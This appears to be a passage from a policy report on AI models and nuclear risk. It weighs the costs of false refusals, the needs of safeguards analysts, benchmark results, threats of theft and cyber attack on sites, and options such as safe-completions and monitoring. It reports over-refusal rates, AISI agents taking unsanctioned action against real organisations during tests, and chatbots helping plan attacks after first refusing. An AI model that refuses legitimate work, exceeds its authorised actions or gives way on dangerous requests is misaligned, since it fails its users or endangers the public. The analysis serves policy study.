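Suppose that 20,000 students, engineers and medical physicists each ask a model 500 nuclear questions a year, or 10 million in total, that a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes on average, and that an hour is worth $100. These figures are invented. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a ranking based on the same kind of paired prompts, reports false-refusal rates from 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 21 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also includes the average of 4.3 per cent, and a much lower rate because most real questions look less suspicious than the ones in that test.

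| False-refusal rate | Wrong refusals per year | Hours lost per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,700 | $0.17 million |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 8,300 | $0.8 million |
| 4.3% | 430,000 | 72,000 | $7 million |
| 21% | 2.1 million | 350,000 | $35 million |

The time lost in the top row is about one person's working year, and in the bottom row it is nearly 200. The value of that time is small next to Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for a nuclear attack. Refusals that cost $7 million a year would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual probability of an attack by 2 in a million. However, the cost of wrong refusals should be compared with what those refusals themselves prevent. Blocking a student's homework prevents nothing, so it is justified only if the developer can't block dangerous requests without blocking the homework too.

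The ten-minute average could also mask large differences in how much time people lose. If 95 of 100 people lost two minutes each and the other five lost two hours and forty minutes each, the average would still be about ten minutes, but those five would account for four-fifths of the lost time. The estimate leaves out people who never get an answer and those who stop asking because they expect a refusal.

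Refusals are more disruptive when a model carries out a long task by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research workflow can stop the whole process. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of refusing each step of a 20-step reactor study, it would finish without a refusal about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 4.3 per cent, it would do so about 42 per cent of the time. A person could restart the work, but the task would then no longer be automatic.

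### Textbooks and other models

When one model refuses a request, people can often turn to a textbook, a colleague or another model, which limits the harm. Amazon's Nova Pro answered all the harmless protein requests, including the more than three-quarters that Claude Opus 4.7 refused. In nuclear engineering, people who switch models don't necessarily get worse answers, at least on textbook questions, since the top scorer on NuclearQAv2, gpt-oss-120B, is an open-weight model.

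But this reply also weakens the case for refusing, because a terrorist can use the same textbooks and models. Refusing to give an answer that is hard to find elsewhere may prevent more harm, but it also hurts the honest user more. The availability of other sources doesn't show that a refusal is worthwhile, because it reduces both the harm to honest users and the benefit of refusing.

Some users also have better alternatives than others. An engineer can ask an experienced colleague, which a terrorist usually can't do safely, but a hospital or reactor company may allow its staff to use only one approved model, while a terrorist can try them all. The choice of models probably matters more for textbook physics and routine dosimetry, because people can look these up without a colleague's help. Access to colleagues probably matters more for the practical details of separating materials from irradiated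 uranium, since written sources leave out much of what experienced people know.

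## Needs of arms control and safeguards analysts

Arms control and safeguards analysts study weapons programmes for their work, so a filter that reacts to topics will flag them more often than students. Students and reactor engineers run into nuclear limits when an ordinary question happens to resemble one about weapons. Anthropic's classifier has already flagged people who were only discussing the news.

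No published study appears to have measured how often models refuse analysts, and an average over all users would barely reflect it. If analysts asked one in every thousand nuclear questions and a model refused half of theirs, that would add only 0.05 percentage points (0.001 × 0.5) to its overall refusal rate on nuclear questions. Much of analysts' work needs no weapons secrets, as four typical tasks show.

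### Estimating how soon a state could have enough material

An analyst who wants to know how soon a state could have enough HEU for a weapon starts with its stock of enriched uranium and the capacity of its centrifuges. Roughly,

time to material = time to prepare the plant + enrichment work still needed ÷ work done per month

As an invented example, suppose a state needs 600 units of work and has a plant ready to run, but outsiders know only that the plant can do between 50 and 300 units a month. Their estimate of the time needed then ranges from two to twelve months. The division is trivial, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

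Iran is the obvious current case. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the IAEA estimates Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the conflict, and that Iran has not said how much survived the attacks or where it is. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report, reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in September that it had done no field verification in Iran for over six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June. No AI model can supply the missing figures, but one could show how much an analyst's assessment changes if half the stock is buried.

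None of this requires weaponization knowledge. The IAEA publishes a standard quantity of material for planning, so the analyst doesn't have to know how much a particular design would use. Estimating how long the state would then need to build the weapon does require that knowledge, so a model has better reason to hold back there.

### Judging whether an experiment has a civil purpose

Iran told the IAEA that some of its research on detonators was for civilian industry. In 2015 the agency acknowledged that such detonators have growing civilian uses, but judged that Iran's had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive. Analysts often face this kind of ambiguity, and a simple rule helps them avoid reading too much into one clue:

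new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the purpose is military ÷ chance if it is civil)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that an experiment belongs to a weapons programme. If weapons programmes are twice as likely as civil ones to buy a certain instrument, the purchase raises the chance only to about 10 per cent. If the laboratory also hides who funds the experiment, and weapons programmes are ten times as likely to do that, the chance rises to about 51 per cent, assuming the two clues are independent. In this invented example, the hidden funding is much stronger evidence than the instrument. An AI model can help an analyst look into funding, publications and staff without discussing weapons.

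The sensitive part is judging how much more useful a technique is in a weapon than in industry. Someone with weapons expertise has to make that judgement, and a weapons programme could learn from a model's explicit answer which work was worth doing.

### Verifying that a warhead is real without revealing its design

If two states agree to dismantle warheads, each will want proof that the other is not handing over dummies. Neither will let foreign inspectors take measurements that reveal a design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only "pass" or "fail", but both sides have to trust the device.

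Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed another solution in 2014. The inspectors first obtain one warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one taken from a deployed missile, and compare the others with it. The host knows how many particles, N, each detector should count for a genuine warhead, and secretly preloads the detector with, for example, 1,000 − N counts. Whatever N is, a genuine warhead brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A dummy would bring some detectors to a different total. To stop the host from loading false numbers, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one they are checking.

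The secret here is N, and researchers don't need it to develop the method. A team at Princeton later demonstrated the idea with cubes of steel and aluminium. Other parts of the problem are ordinary statistics. If a host presents 100 warheads, 10 of them fake, inspectors who test 20 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. A model could help with all of this, although a keyword filter might flag a long conversation about neutrons and warheads.

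### Tracing illicit procurement

States that cannot openly buy parts for an enrichment plant tend to order them through front companies, as the A.Q. Khan network's customers did. Analysts look for these orders in customs data, company registers and shipping records. The work is mostly tedious matching, such as noticing that two firms share a director whose name appears in two alphabets. Language models are well suited to this work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting governments coordinate their controls, publishes its lists of restricted goods, so analysts can tell which items matter without secret knowledge.

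Screening trade records produces many false alarms. If 20 of 100,000 shipments were illicit, and a model found 18 of them but also flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged shipments would be illicit. A person would have to check each one before naming a company in public. The work becomes sensitive if the user asks how a buyer could avoid detection, but a model can decline to answer that and still help match names.

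### How verification bodies use AI

Inspectors collect far more data than they can examine by hand. In 2025 the IAEA ran almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, together they would take about 74 million a year.

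The IAEA discussed what AI could do about this with 30 outside experts in January 2025. The workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that AI already helps to review surveillance footage and to find and rank relevant open sources. It also says that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, partly because language models will continue to produce plausible falsehoods. It suggests considering smaller and more transparent models for sorting text. Citizen Portal reports that Grossi has also publicly rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform".

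The European Union has its own inspectors, who check thousands of hours of video from its nuclear sites. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* says that a new tool cuts manual review by 98 per cent. The tool's value also depends on how rarely it discards footage of someone moving material, which the time saved doesn't measure. *FATCAT*, a research project on IAEA surveillance images, pairs general-purpose image models with human reviewers.

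US national laboratories are studying how AI can be used to analyze open sources. In *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, Argonne researchers tested whether language models can extract locations from text. The difficulties included vague descriptions, misinformation and places that share a name. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge summary, describes how the IAEA uses AI on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states have declared all their nuclear activities. It also warns that AI could be used to fake satellite images.

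The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization monitors for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of more than 300 stations. It used machine learning before chatbots became popular. One of its programs, NET-VISA, finds the set of events that best explains the signals from all the stations together, and human analysts review the results.

Most of these are specialised tools that the organisations run themselves, so a chatbot's refusals hardly affect them. Refusals matter more to an analyst at a small institute with a subscription to a commercial model.

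### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest public test of models on nuclear policy is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI data company Scale AI. It tests eight models on 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each are about arms control, non-proliferation (how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to seek nuclear weapons). Changing which country the model advises and adding sentences that frame the situation turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model received every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

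Each prompt is a multiple-choice question with no right answer, so the benchmark measures a model's tendencies rather than its skill as an analyst. The table gives results for the two subjects closest to analysts' work.

| Model | Arms control: declined to cooperate | Arms control: same answer all five times | Non-proliferation: chose the most forceful option | Non-proliferation: same answer all five times |
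|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 63% | 5% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 75% | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 5% | 67% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 77% | 8% | 55% |

The eight models gave different answers from one another, and the same model often gave different answers when a prompt was repeated. Across all eight, the five answers matched for 65 per cent of arms control prompts and 63 per cent of non-proliferation prompts, compared with 43 per cent of escalation prompts. An analyst who asks only once may therefore quote an answer the model would not repeat. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) advises evaluators to repeat each prompt and shuffle the options for this reason.

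The arms control results are hard to interpret because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Real negotiations are largely about such conditions. One worked example also labels a military operation "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". This may be only a slip in the appendix, but if the scoring used those labels, the results for that scenario would be reversed.

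Refusals had almost no effect. GLM refused five times and GPT once, or about one refusal in 63,000 responses. In one case, GLM declined to advise on whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests. Another 223 responses, 212 of them from GLM, failed for other reasons, such as lacking a valid answer.

This is good evidence that these models will discuss nuclear policy, including whether to launch a nuclear strike. We can learn very little from it about the four tasks above, because the scenarios contain no technical information about weapons. The models are also not the newest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's successors may not match its perfect record here, since Claude Fable 5 refused far more biomedical questions than older Claude models did.

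### Unequal access

Analysts who work for the US government may be able to avoid the limits on commercial AI models, for instance through the weapons laboratories' arrangements with AI companies. An academic in Brazil or a researcher at a small European institute has no equivalent arrangement.

Some of the new training also goes mainly to people close to government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, runs a programme that gives nuclear policy specialists direct experience of AI tools. Its first group has 26 members, chosen from over 100 applicants. The institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists the US military, civilian agencies and national laboratories among their employers.

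Outsiders sometimes correct governments. In 2002 US officials said that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for uranium centrifuges. Department of Energy experts doubted this, and David Albright, who ran a small independent institute, made the dispute public. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Someone checking such a claim today would want to ask a model whether the tubes suited a centrifuge, which is close to what a buyer of centrifuge parts would ask. If models answered only government analysts, the public would find it harder to test the government's claims.

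Analysts may also lose access because of their nationality. The US order of June 2026 that suspended access to two Anthropic models covered all foreign nationals, and most of the IAEA's staff are not American. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* also invites universities, foundations and non-governmental organisations to help improve the agency's methods. Independent analysts can fall back on open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once analysts have a copy, but these may be weaker at long or difficult work.

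### Why a claim to be an analyst is not enough

An impostor would type "I am a safeguards analyst" at least as readily as a real analyst would, so the claim provides almost no evidence and multiplies the odds in the formula above by about one. An employer's name is better evidence, but not conclusive. Khan, for example, had a legitimate job in the European centrifuge industry when he stole its plans.

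The questions themselves can also be nearly the same.

| Task | An analyst asks | A weapons programme asks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to material | How soon could this state have enough? | How large a plant do we need? |
| Reported experiment | Is the civil explanation believable? | Which civil explanation would people believe? |
| Warhead dismantlement | Could a fake pass this inspection? | How could our fake pass? |
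| Procurement | Which orders suggest a hidden buyer? | Which of our orders look suspicious? |

Analysts' questions most closely resemble a cheater's when they concern warhead inspections, because anyone designing an inspection has to look for ways to cheat it. But the states that would cheat on dismantlement already have nuclear weapons and their own experts, so a chatbot would add little. The resemblance is more worrying for questions about procurement and experiments, where a government with a young weapons programme might learn how to make its activities look innocent.

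A developer can reduce the problem by looking at what the user supplies. An analyst usually has a shipment, a satellite image or a government's claim and wants to know what it means, while someone with something to hide is more likely to want a plan that will survive scrutiny. This test will sometimes fail, because an impostor could present his own plan as a suspicious case he had found. Most analysts could still get help with the arithmetic, translation, statistics and record-matching that make up much of their work, since the developer doesn't need to trust their stated identity to help with those tasks. For the remaining questions, such as whether a technique makes sense only in a weapon, a developer would need to check the user's identity and purpose, and even a genuine analyst may have no good reason to get the answer from a commercial model.

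## Refusing help with acquiring, stealing or smuggling material

Arms control analysts often have good reasons to ask about enrichment plants or suspicious orders, but very few people need to know how a particular site guards its plutonium. Most of them work for the site or its regulator and have better sources than a chatbot. Refusing to help with theft therefore withholds little that honest users need. If fissile material is the binding barrier, it also withholds help from malicious users at the step where that help would matter most.

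Help with theft could do far more damage than help with design, because the chance of getting material could rise much more than the chance of making a device work. Refusing to help with theft also makes sense if material is not the binding barrier, because someone planning to sabotage a reactor would want much of the same information about buildings, guards and staff.

However, a model would have been little help in some known thefts. The engineer who stole nuclear material from the Luch facility in 1992 already knew the site because he worked there. Refusals matter more for outsiders, who have to learn about a site before they can steal from it.

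### The 2025 workshops

The main public work on this subject comes from the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the research centre that published Lackner and Kara's paper. The two organisations held virtual meetings with AI developers and nuclear security experts in July and October 2025, and consulted other experts separately. On 2 December they also held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion, with speakers from INTERPOL, the IAEA and an Austrian research institute.

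The workshops concentrated on the theft of Category I material and on sabotage severe enough to harm people outside a site. Lackner and Kara left out the theft of radioactive sources and the weaknesses of AI systems that nuclear sites use themselves. They focused on site security partly because experts could discuss it without going into the technical details of weapons.

The workshops started from the claim that access to material is the main bottleneck, which is why theft was one of their two subjects. They did not test that claim.

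Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three stages: choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying out the attack. The participants generally agreed that AI models would help most with choosing a target and planning, because those stages depend on gathering and interpreting information. They expected models to make existing kinds of attack quicker and easier to plan, and did not foresee entirely new ones. An attack on the highest-risk sites would probably still require someone to get inside.

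The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar view in a January 2026 report, which describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. It adds that models could help outsiders deceive or manipulate a site's staff. That would matter for theft because an outsider who recruits an insider gains much of what the insider knows. The Forum calls its list of capabilities preliminary, and neither report describes an experiment.

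The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and Kara appeared on the December panel as its AI Safety Manager, although Lackner and Kara say that their findings are their own. Neither report names the workshop participants or gives their number, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the phrase "generally agreed".

### Why choosing a target matters

Help choosing a target is useful to a thief only if some sites are easier to rob than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sites hold enough material for a bomb, and that a theft would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at 95 of them and a 1 in 100 chance at the other five.

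| Chance that the group picks a weak site | Chance that the theft succeeds | The same, after the five weak sites reach the standard of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a random choice) | 0.00145 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.0028 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If a model raised a thief's chance of picking a weak site from 5 to 20 per cent, it would nearly double the chance of a successful theft. Perfect information would make success almost seven times as likely. But if the five weak sites were guarded as well as the others, knowing which site to choose would no longer help. Refusals and better guarding can therefore partly substitute for each other, though better guarding also works against thieves who never use a model.

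The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because few groups could operate in every country that has such a site. A group that could reach only two or three sites would gain much less from comparing them.

There is a little evidence that models help with this kind of research. University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Plotting an attack on infrastructure used to require a team* (2026) describes a study of how people with different levels of skill could use public data and generative AI to research infrastructure targets. Low-skill users could identify a facility's basic features from free satellite images. With an AI model, they drew more sophisticated conclusions than the researchers would normally expect from untrained people. The study was about infrastructure in general, and a sophisticated conclusion can still be wrong. Nuclear sites also have defences that satellites can't see.

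A second Vienna Center report, *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026), treats the amount of public information about nuclear sites as a vulnerability in itself. It draws on a workshop of 20 experts, funded by the Canadian government. It only slightly confirms the first report, since the two share a lead author and the second cites the first on this point.

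### Why these requests are hard to recognise

Someone planning a theft might ask questions very similar to those that other people ask for legitimate reasons. A haulier may ask what paperwork a radioactive shipment needs, a personnel manager may ask how to vet security guards, and an engineer may ask why a door alarm keeps failing. A resident may want a summary of the planning application for a building near her village. None of them needs any weaponization knowledge.

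The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes nuclear security from biology and chemistry, where a developer can identify some knowledge that is dangerous in itself. The knowledge that would help someone steal plutonium is mostly about guarded buildings, computer networks, transport and people, and much of it applies equally to a bank or an airport.

Two of the usual model protections therefore work less well. Filtering documents about nuclear weapons out of the training data would not remove any of this knowledge. A classifier that looks for signs of weapons development might miss a conversation about fences and shift patterns. Anthropic and the NNSA have not said whether their indicators cover theft.

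A broader classifier would have trouble with false alarms because conversations about shipping, staffing and computer security far outnumber those about nuclear physics. If it screened a hundred times as many conversations, with the same number of concerning ones and the same false-positive rate, it would flag about a hundred times as many innocent conversations.

A rule against helping people defeat the security of any guarded site would cover nuclear stores without the model having to recognise them. When a request is ambiguous, the model could be more cautious if the site appears to be nuclear. Account monitoring would also help, since a series of questions about one site's guards, deliveries and employees is more revealing than any single question.

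### Possible responses

Four more specific responses are worth comparing. They differ most in whether they would still work against someone who uses an open-weight model.

| Response | Who has to act | Does it work if the thief uses an open-weight model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to piece together non-public site details | AI developers | No | Blocks some journalists and residents |
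| Flagging attempts to buy or move controlled material | AI developers | No | False alarms about licensed firms |
| Limiting agents that can place orders | AI developers and sellers | Only if sellers check buyers too | Slower purchases for licensed buyers |
| Publishing less detail about sites | Regulators | Yes, for details not already public | Less public scrutiny |

**Piecing together site details.** Participants in Lackner and Kara's workshops worried that a model might fill in what a regulator had blacked out of a public document. This suggests that a model should be free to summarise the published parts of a licence application, but shouldn't guess at the redacted parts or combine details into an account of how a site protects its material. It could still summarise the planning application for the resident who asked about it.

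The rule is harder to apply when nobody has marked the sensitive part. A model may not know that a detail it has inferred is secret, and a developer can't give it a list of every site's secrets without creating a dangerous document. Judging the answer by its subject would be more practical. The model would be cautious about any detailed account of a nuclear site's defences, even one drawn entirely from public sources. Some reporters investigating poor security would then have to do that part of their work without the model.

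**Buying and moving material.** Private individuals have no lawful reason to buy HEU or plutonium, so a request for help buying some is much easier to judge than a question about alarms. A model should refuse, and the developer should have a person review the account. Most such requests will probably be jokes, fiction or attempted fraud, but a genuine one would be valuable to the police. Sellers of stolen material and terrorist buyers seem to have rarely found each other, and a model that helped them do so would remove one of the obstacles to getting material.

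Requests about moving material are more ambiguous, because licensed companies ship radioactive goods every day. Lackner and Kara also warn that AI could help a criminal pose as a trusted supplier. Developers can do little once a convincing forged letter exists, so a nuclear site is better protected if it confirms the sender's licence directly with the issuing authority.

**Agents that place orders.** An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by sending messages or buying things. Developers could require a person to approve any order for controlled goods, and sellers could refuse such orders from agents. Few honest users would notice. Caution is also warranted when users mean no harm, because agents may act without permission. *Incident Report*, by the British government institute AISI, describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one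 of the institute's routine cyber tests.

These limits would do little to stop a terrorist from getting fissile material, which is not sold to the public. They would be more useful against a state that wants parts for an enrichment plant, as the A.Q. Khan network's customers did, or against someone ordering radioactive sources.

Regulators could publish less about nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum points out that openness about these sites used to carry less risk, because people had to request documents and read them one by one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it already withholds information about the physical and cyber security of nuclear power facilities. Any further restriction would therefore have to cover less obviously sensitive documents, such as environmental reports.

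This is the only one of the four responses that also limits what an open-weight model can find. It still has gaps. Regulators can't recall old documents, and Lackner and Kara mention that information about one site can reveal something about others of the same design. If two countries have similar plants, each country's secrecy therefore depends partly on the other's.

Secrecy can also make security worse. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998 the NRC had staged mock attacks at 57 American nuclear power plants, and guards at 27 of them failed to prevent a simulated meltdown. The industry pushed for an end to the exercises, and the NRC cancelled them. It restored them only after dissenting staff took their concerns to the press.

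A regulator can reduce this conflict by publishing results without the details behind them, for example by reporting that 27 of 57 plants failed but not which ones or why.

### What the 2026 cyber tests mean for nuclear sites

Models became much better at attacking computer systems in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long human experts would need for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in an estimate from the previous November. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted.

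AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", is closer to what a power station would face. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about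 7 to 65 per cent.

These networks were much easier targets than a nuclear site should be. They were small, they had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. The tests also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, describes a later test on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On separate evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51. If those scores reflect how well models avoid notice on a guarded network, they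 have improved faster at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them undetected.

American nuclear plants isolate their critical safety and security systems from the internet, according to *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* by NEI, the industry's own association. That makes the AISI results less worrying for those systems, since an attacker would not begin with access. But the isolation may weaken, because Case Lackner and Zarka expect some facilities to go from hundreds of connected devices to thousands or even tens of thousands. Greater connectivity creates more points of entry, according to slides published by ONR, the British nuclear regulator. Isolating the critical systems also doesn't protect confidential files on an office network, and those files could help someone plan a theft.

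A cyber attack could support a theft of plutonium, for example by making intruders harder to detect, but someone would still have to go and take the material. To use invented numbers, suppose that a theft has a 0.001 chance of success without such support and a 0.002 chance with it. If better models raised the chance that the cyber attack worked from 10 to 50 per cent, the theft's overall chance of success would rise by about a third, from 0.0011 to 0.0015. The effect would be larger at a site that relied heavily on electronic detection and had few guards.

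Progress in hacking could increase the risk of sabotage more than the risk of theft, because a saboteur doesn't have to carry anything away. But Lackner and Kara think a saboteur would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk sites.

### Why most of the work falls on nuclear operators and regulators

Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, because nuclear sites differ too much, and too much about them is secret, for a developer to block every harmful request. An operator knows its own site and can prepare for intruders helped by any AI model.

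They also argue that developers can't control open-weight models once people have copies, and newer evidence supports this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests of these models.

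If the same gap applied to planning a theft, a refusal by the developer of a leading closed model would delay access to that level of help by well under a year. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. Rebuilding a fence or replacing a detection system at a nuclear site can take years, so if the delay were only a few months, operators would have to start such work before the models that worry them become freely available.

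The conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, since it assigns most of the work to somebody else. The argument from open-weight models is sound regardless of who paid for the workshops, but it shows only that refusals can't be the main defence. Refusals can still be useful, because some would-be thieves will use whichever chatbot they already have, and a developer that reviews accounts may notice them.

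How well regulators oversee security also matters. Lyman argues that the NRC is weakening its oversight just as AI and drones increase the threat. In April 2026 its commissioners decided that by 2028 plant owners would run their own mock attacks, with the NRC only observing. The agency has also cut resources for some routine physical and cyber security inspections by more than half. Lyman has long campaigned for stricter rules, and he is writing about power plants, where the main danger is sabotage, rather than stores of HEU or plutonium. But if guards and inspections get worse, any help a model gives an attacker becomes more dangerous, and developers have more reason to refuse it.

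Developers don't know which details of a site are sensitive, and operators often don't know what the latest models can do with them, so neither can judge these risks well alone. Lackner and Kara therefore recommend regular, informal meetings where both could share sensitive information without attribution. Regulators could use these meetings to learn which published documents a model can make useful to a thief, and decide what to withhold before the next licence application goes online.

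## Choosing how tightly to restrict

A developer could learn which requests are worrying by meeting with nuclear operators, but it would still have to decide how its models should respond. It has six main options, and most developers combine several of them.

| Option | What it stops | Whom it burdens | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the whole topic | Most openly nuclear requests, dangerous or not | Students, engineers, medical physicists, analysts | The user disguises the topic or switches models |
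| Refusing only specified weaponization and acquisition requests | The help most useful to an attacker | A few historians, reporters and specialists | The user splits the task into innocent-looking parts |
| Partial answers | Details that a user could act on | Honest users who need those details | General answers add up, or the model misjudges a detail |
| Monitoring without blocking | Persistent misuse, once it has begun | Reviewers, and users with confidential work | One answer is enough, or nobody acts in time |
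| Verified access | Anonymous use of sensitive help | People without a recognised employer | An approved user is dishonest or loses control of an account |
| Removing training data | Recall of the removed material | Users with questions on nearby subjects | The user supplies the missing documents |

### Broad and narrow refusals

Refusing all nuclear questions is simple to enforce but very wasteful. With the earlier invented figures for lost time (10 million questions a year, ten minutes per refusal and $100 an hour), a complete ban would cost about $167 million a year. It would be worth that only if it cut the annual probability of a $4 trillion attack by about 4 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the risk in the example that assumed 1 in 5,000 a year, but only about 1/800 of the risk in Bunn's example.

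Even if Bunn's numbers are right, the case for a broad ban depends on how much more it would reduce the risk than a narrow ban, which already covers device design, production help and theft. The extra refusals would mostly concern reactor physics, medicine and history, which an attacker can look up, so they would probably reduce the risk by much less than one part in 800.

A narrow ban depends on the developer drawing a sensible line between physics and weaponization, and on refusals holding, which they often don't. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing.

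### Partial answers

A model can also explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to judge whether a request sounded malicious, which made them easy to mislead. For example, o3 answered in full a neutrally worded request for details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a request for the same details that sounded slightly more suspicious.

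The newer method judges the answer instead of the request. During training, one score measures how safe an answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. Suggesting a safe alternative counts as helpful too. The model's reward is

r = h × s

The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
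| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A general explanation scores much higher than a flat refusal, which is the point of the method. But the response in the last row scores highest, because extra helpfulness can make up for a minor breach of the rules. That may be acceptable for many subjects, but for a problem that arises only in nuclear weapons, a developer would want an answer with even a small useful detail to score close to zero for safety.

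Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In a second pair of models that differed only in that training, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests but not on malicious ones. Other differences therefore probably explain much of GPT-5's gain on malicious requests.

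On 620 prompts about biological weapons, the two matched models were about equally safe, and the one with the new training scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness on a four-point scale. When the production models gave unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's rules also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the matched safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent.

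These are good results, although OpenAI was testing its own method and relied mostly on AI graders. The main results don't include a separate test on nuclear questions. Answers also score as helpful for offering safety advice and alternatives, which may be no use to an engineer who needs a number. Partial answers are much more useful for a history essay on the Manhattan Project than for a criticality calculation, which requires the details.

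### Monitoring without blocking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, accepts monitoring as a protection if it can stop malicious users before they cause too much harm. Monitoring suits nuclear weapons unusually well. Someone who gets a dangerous answer about explosives might use it the same day, but someone who gets one about a nuclear device still needs fissile material, helpers and probably months of work. Even if a reviewer takes a week to notice the conversation, there may still be time to alert the police.

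The main exception is a group that already has fissile material and is trying to finish a device before investigators find it. Monitoring also achieves nothing if the group copies what it needs and nobody can identify the account's user. It therefore makes sense to refuse device-design questions and monitor ambiguous ones. Anthropic can use the classifier it built with the NNSA in roughly this way.

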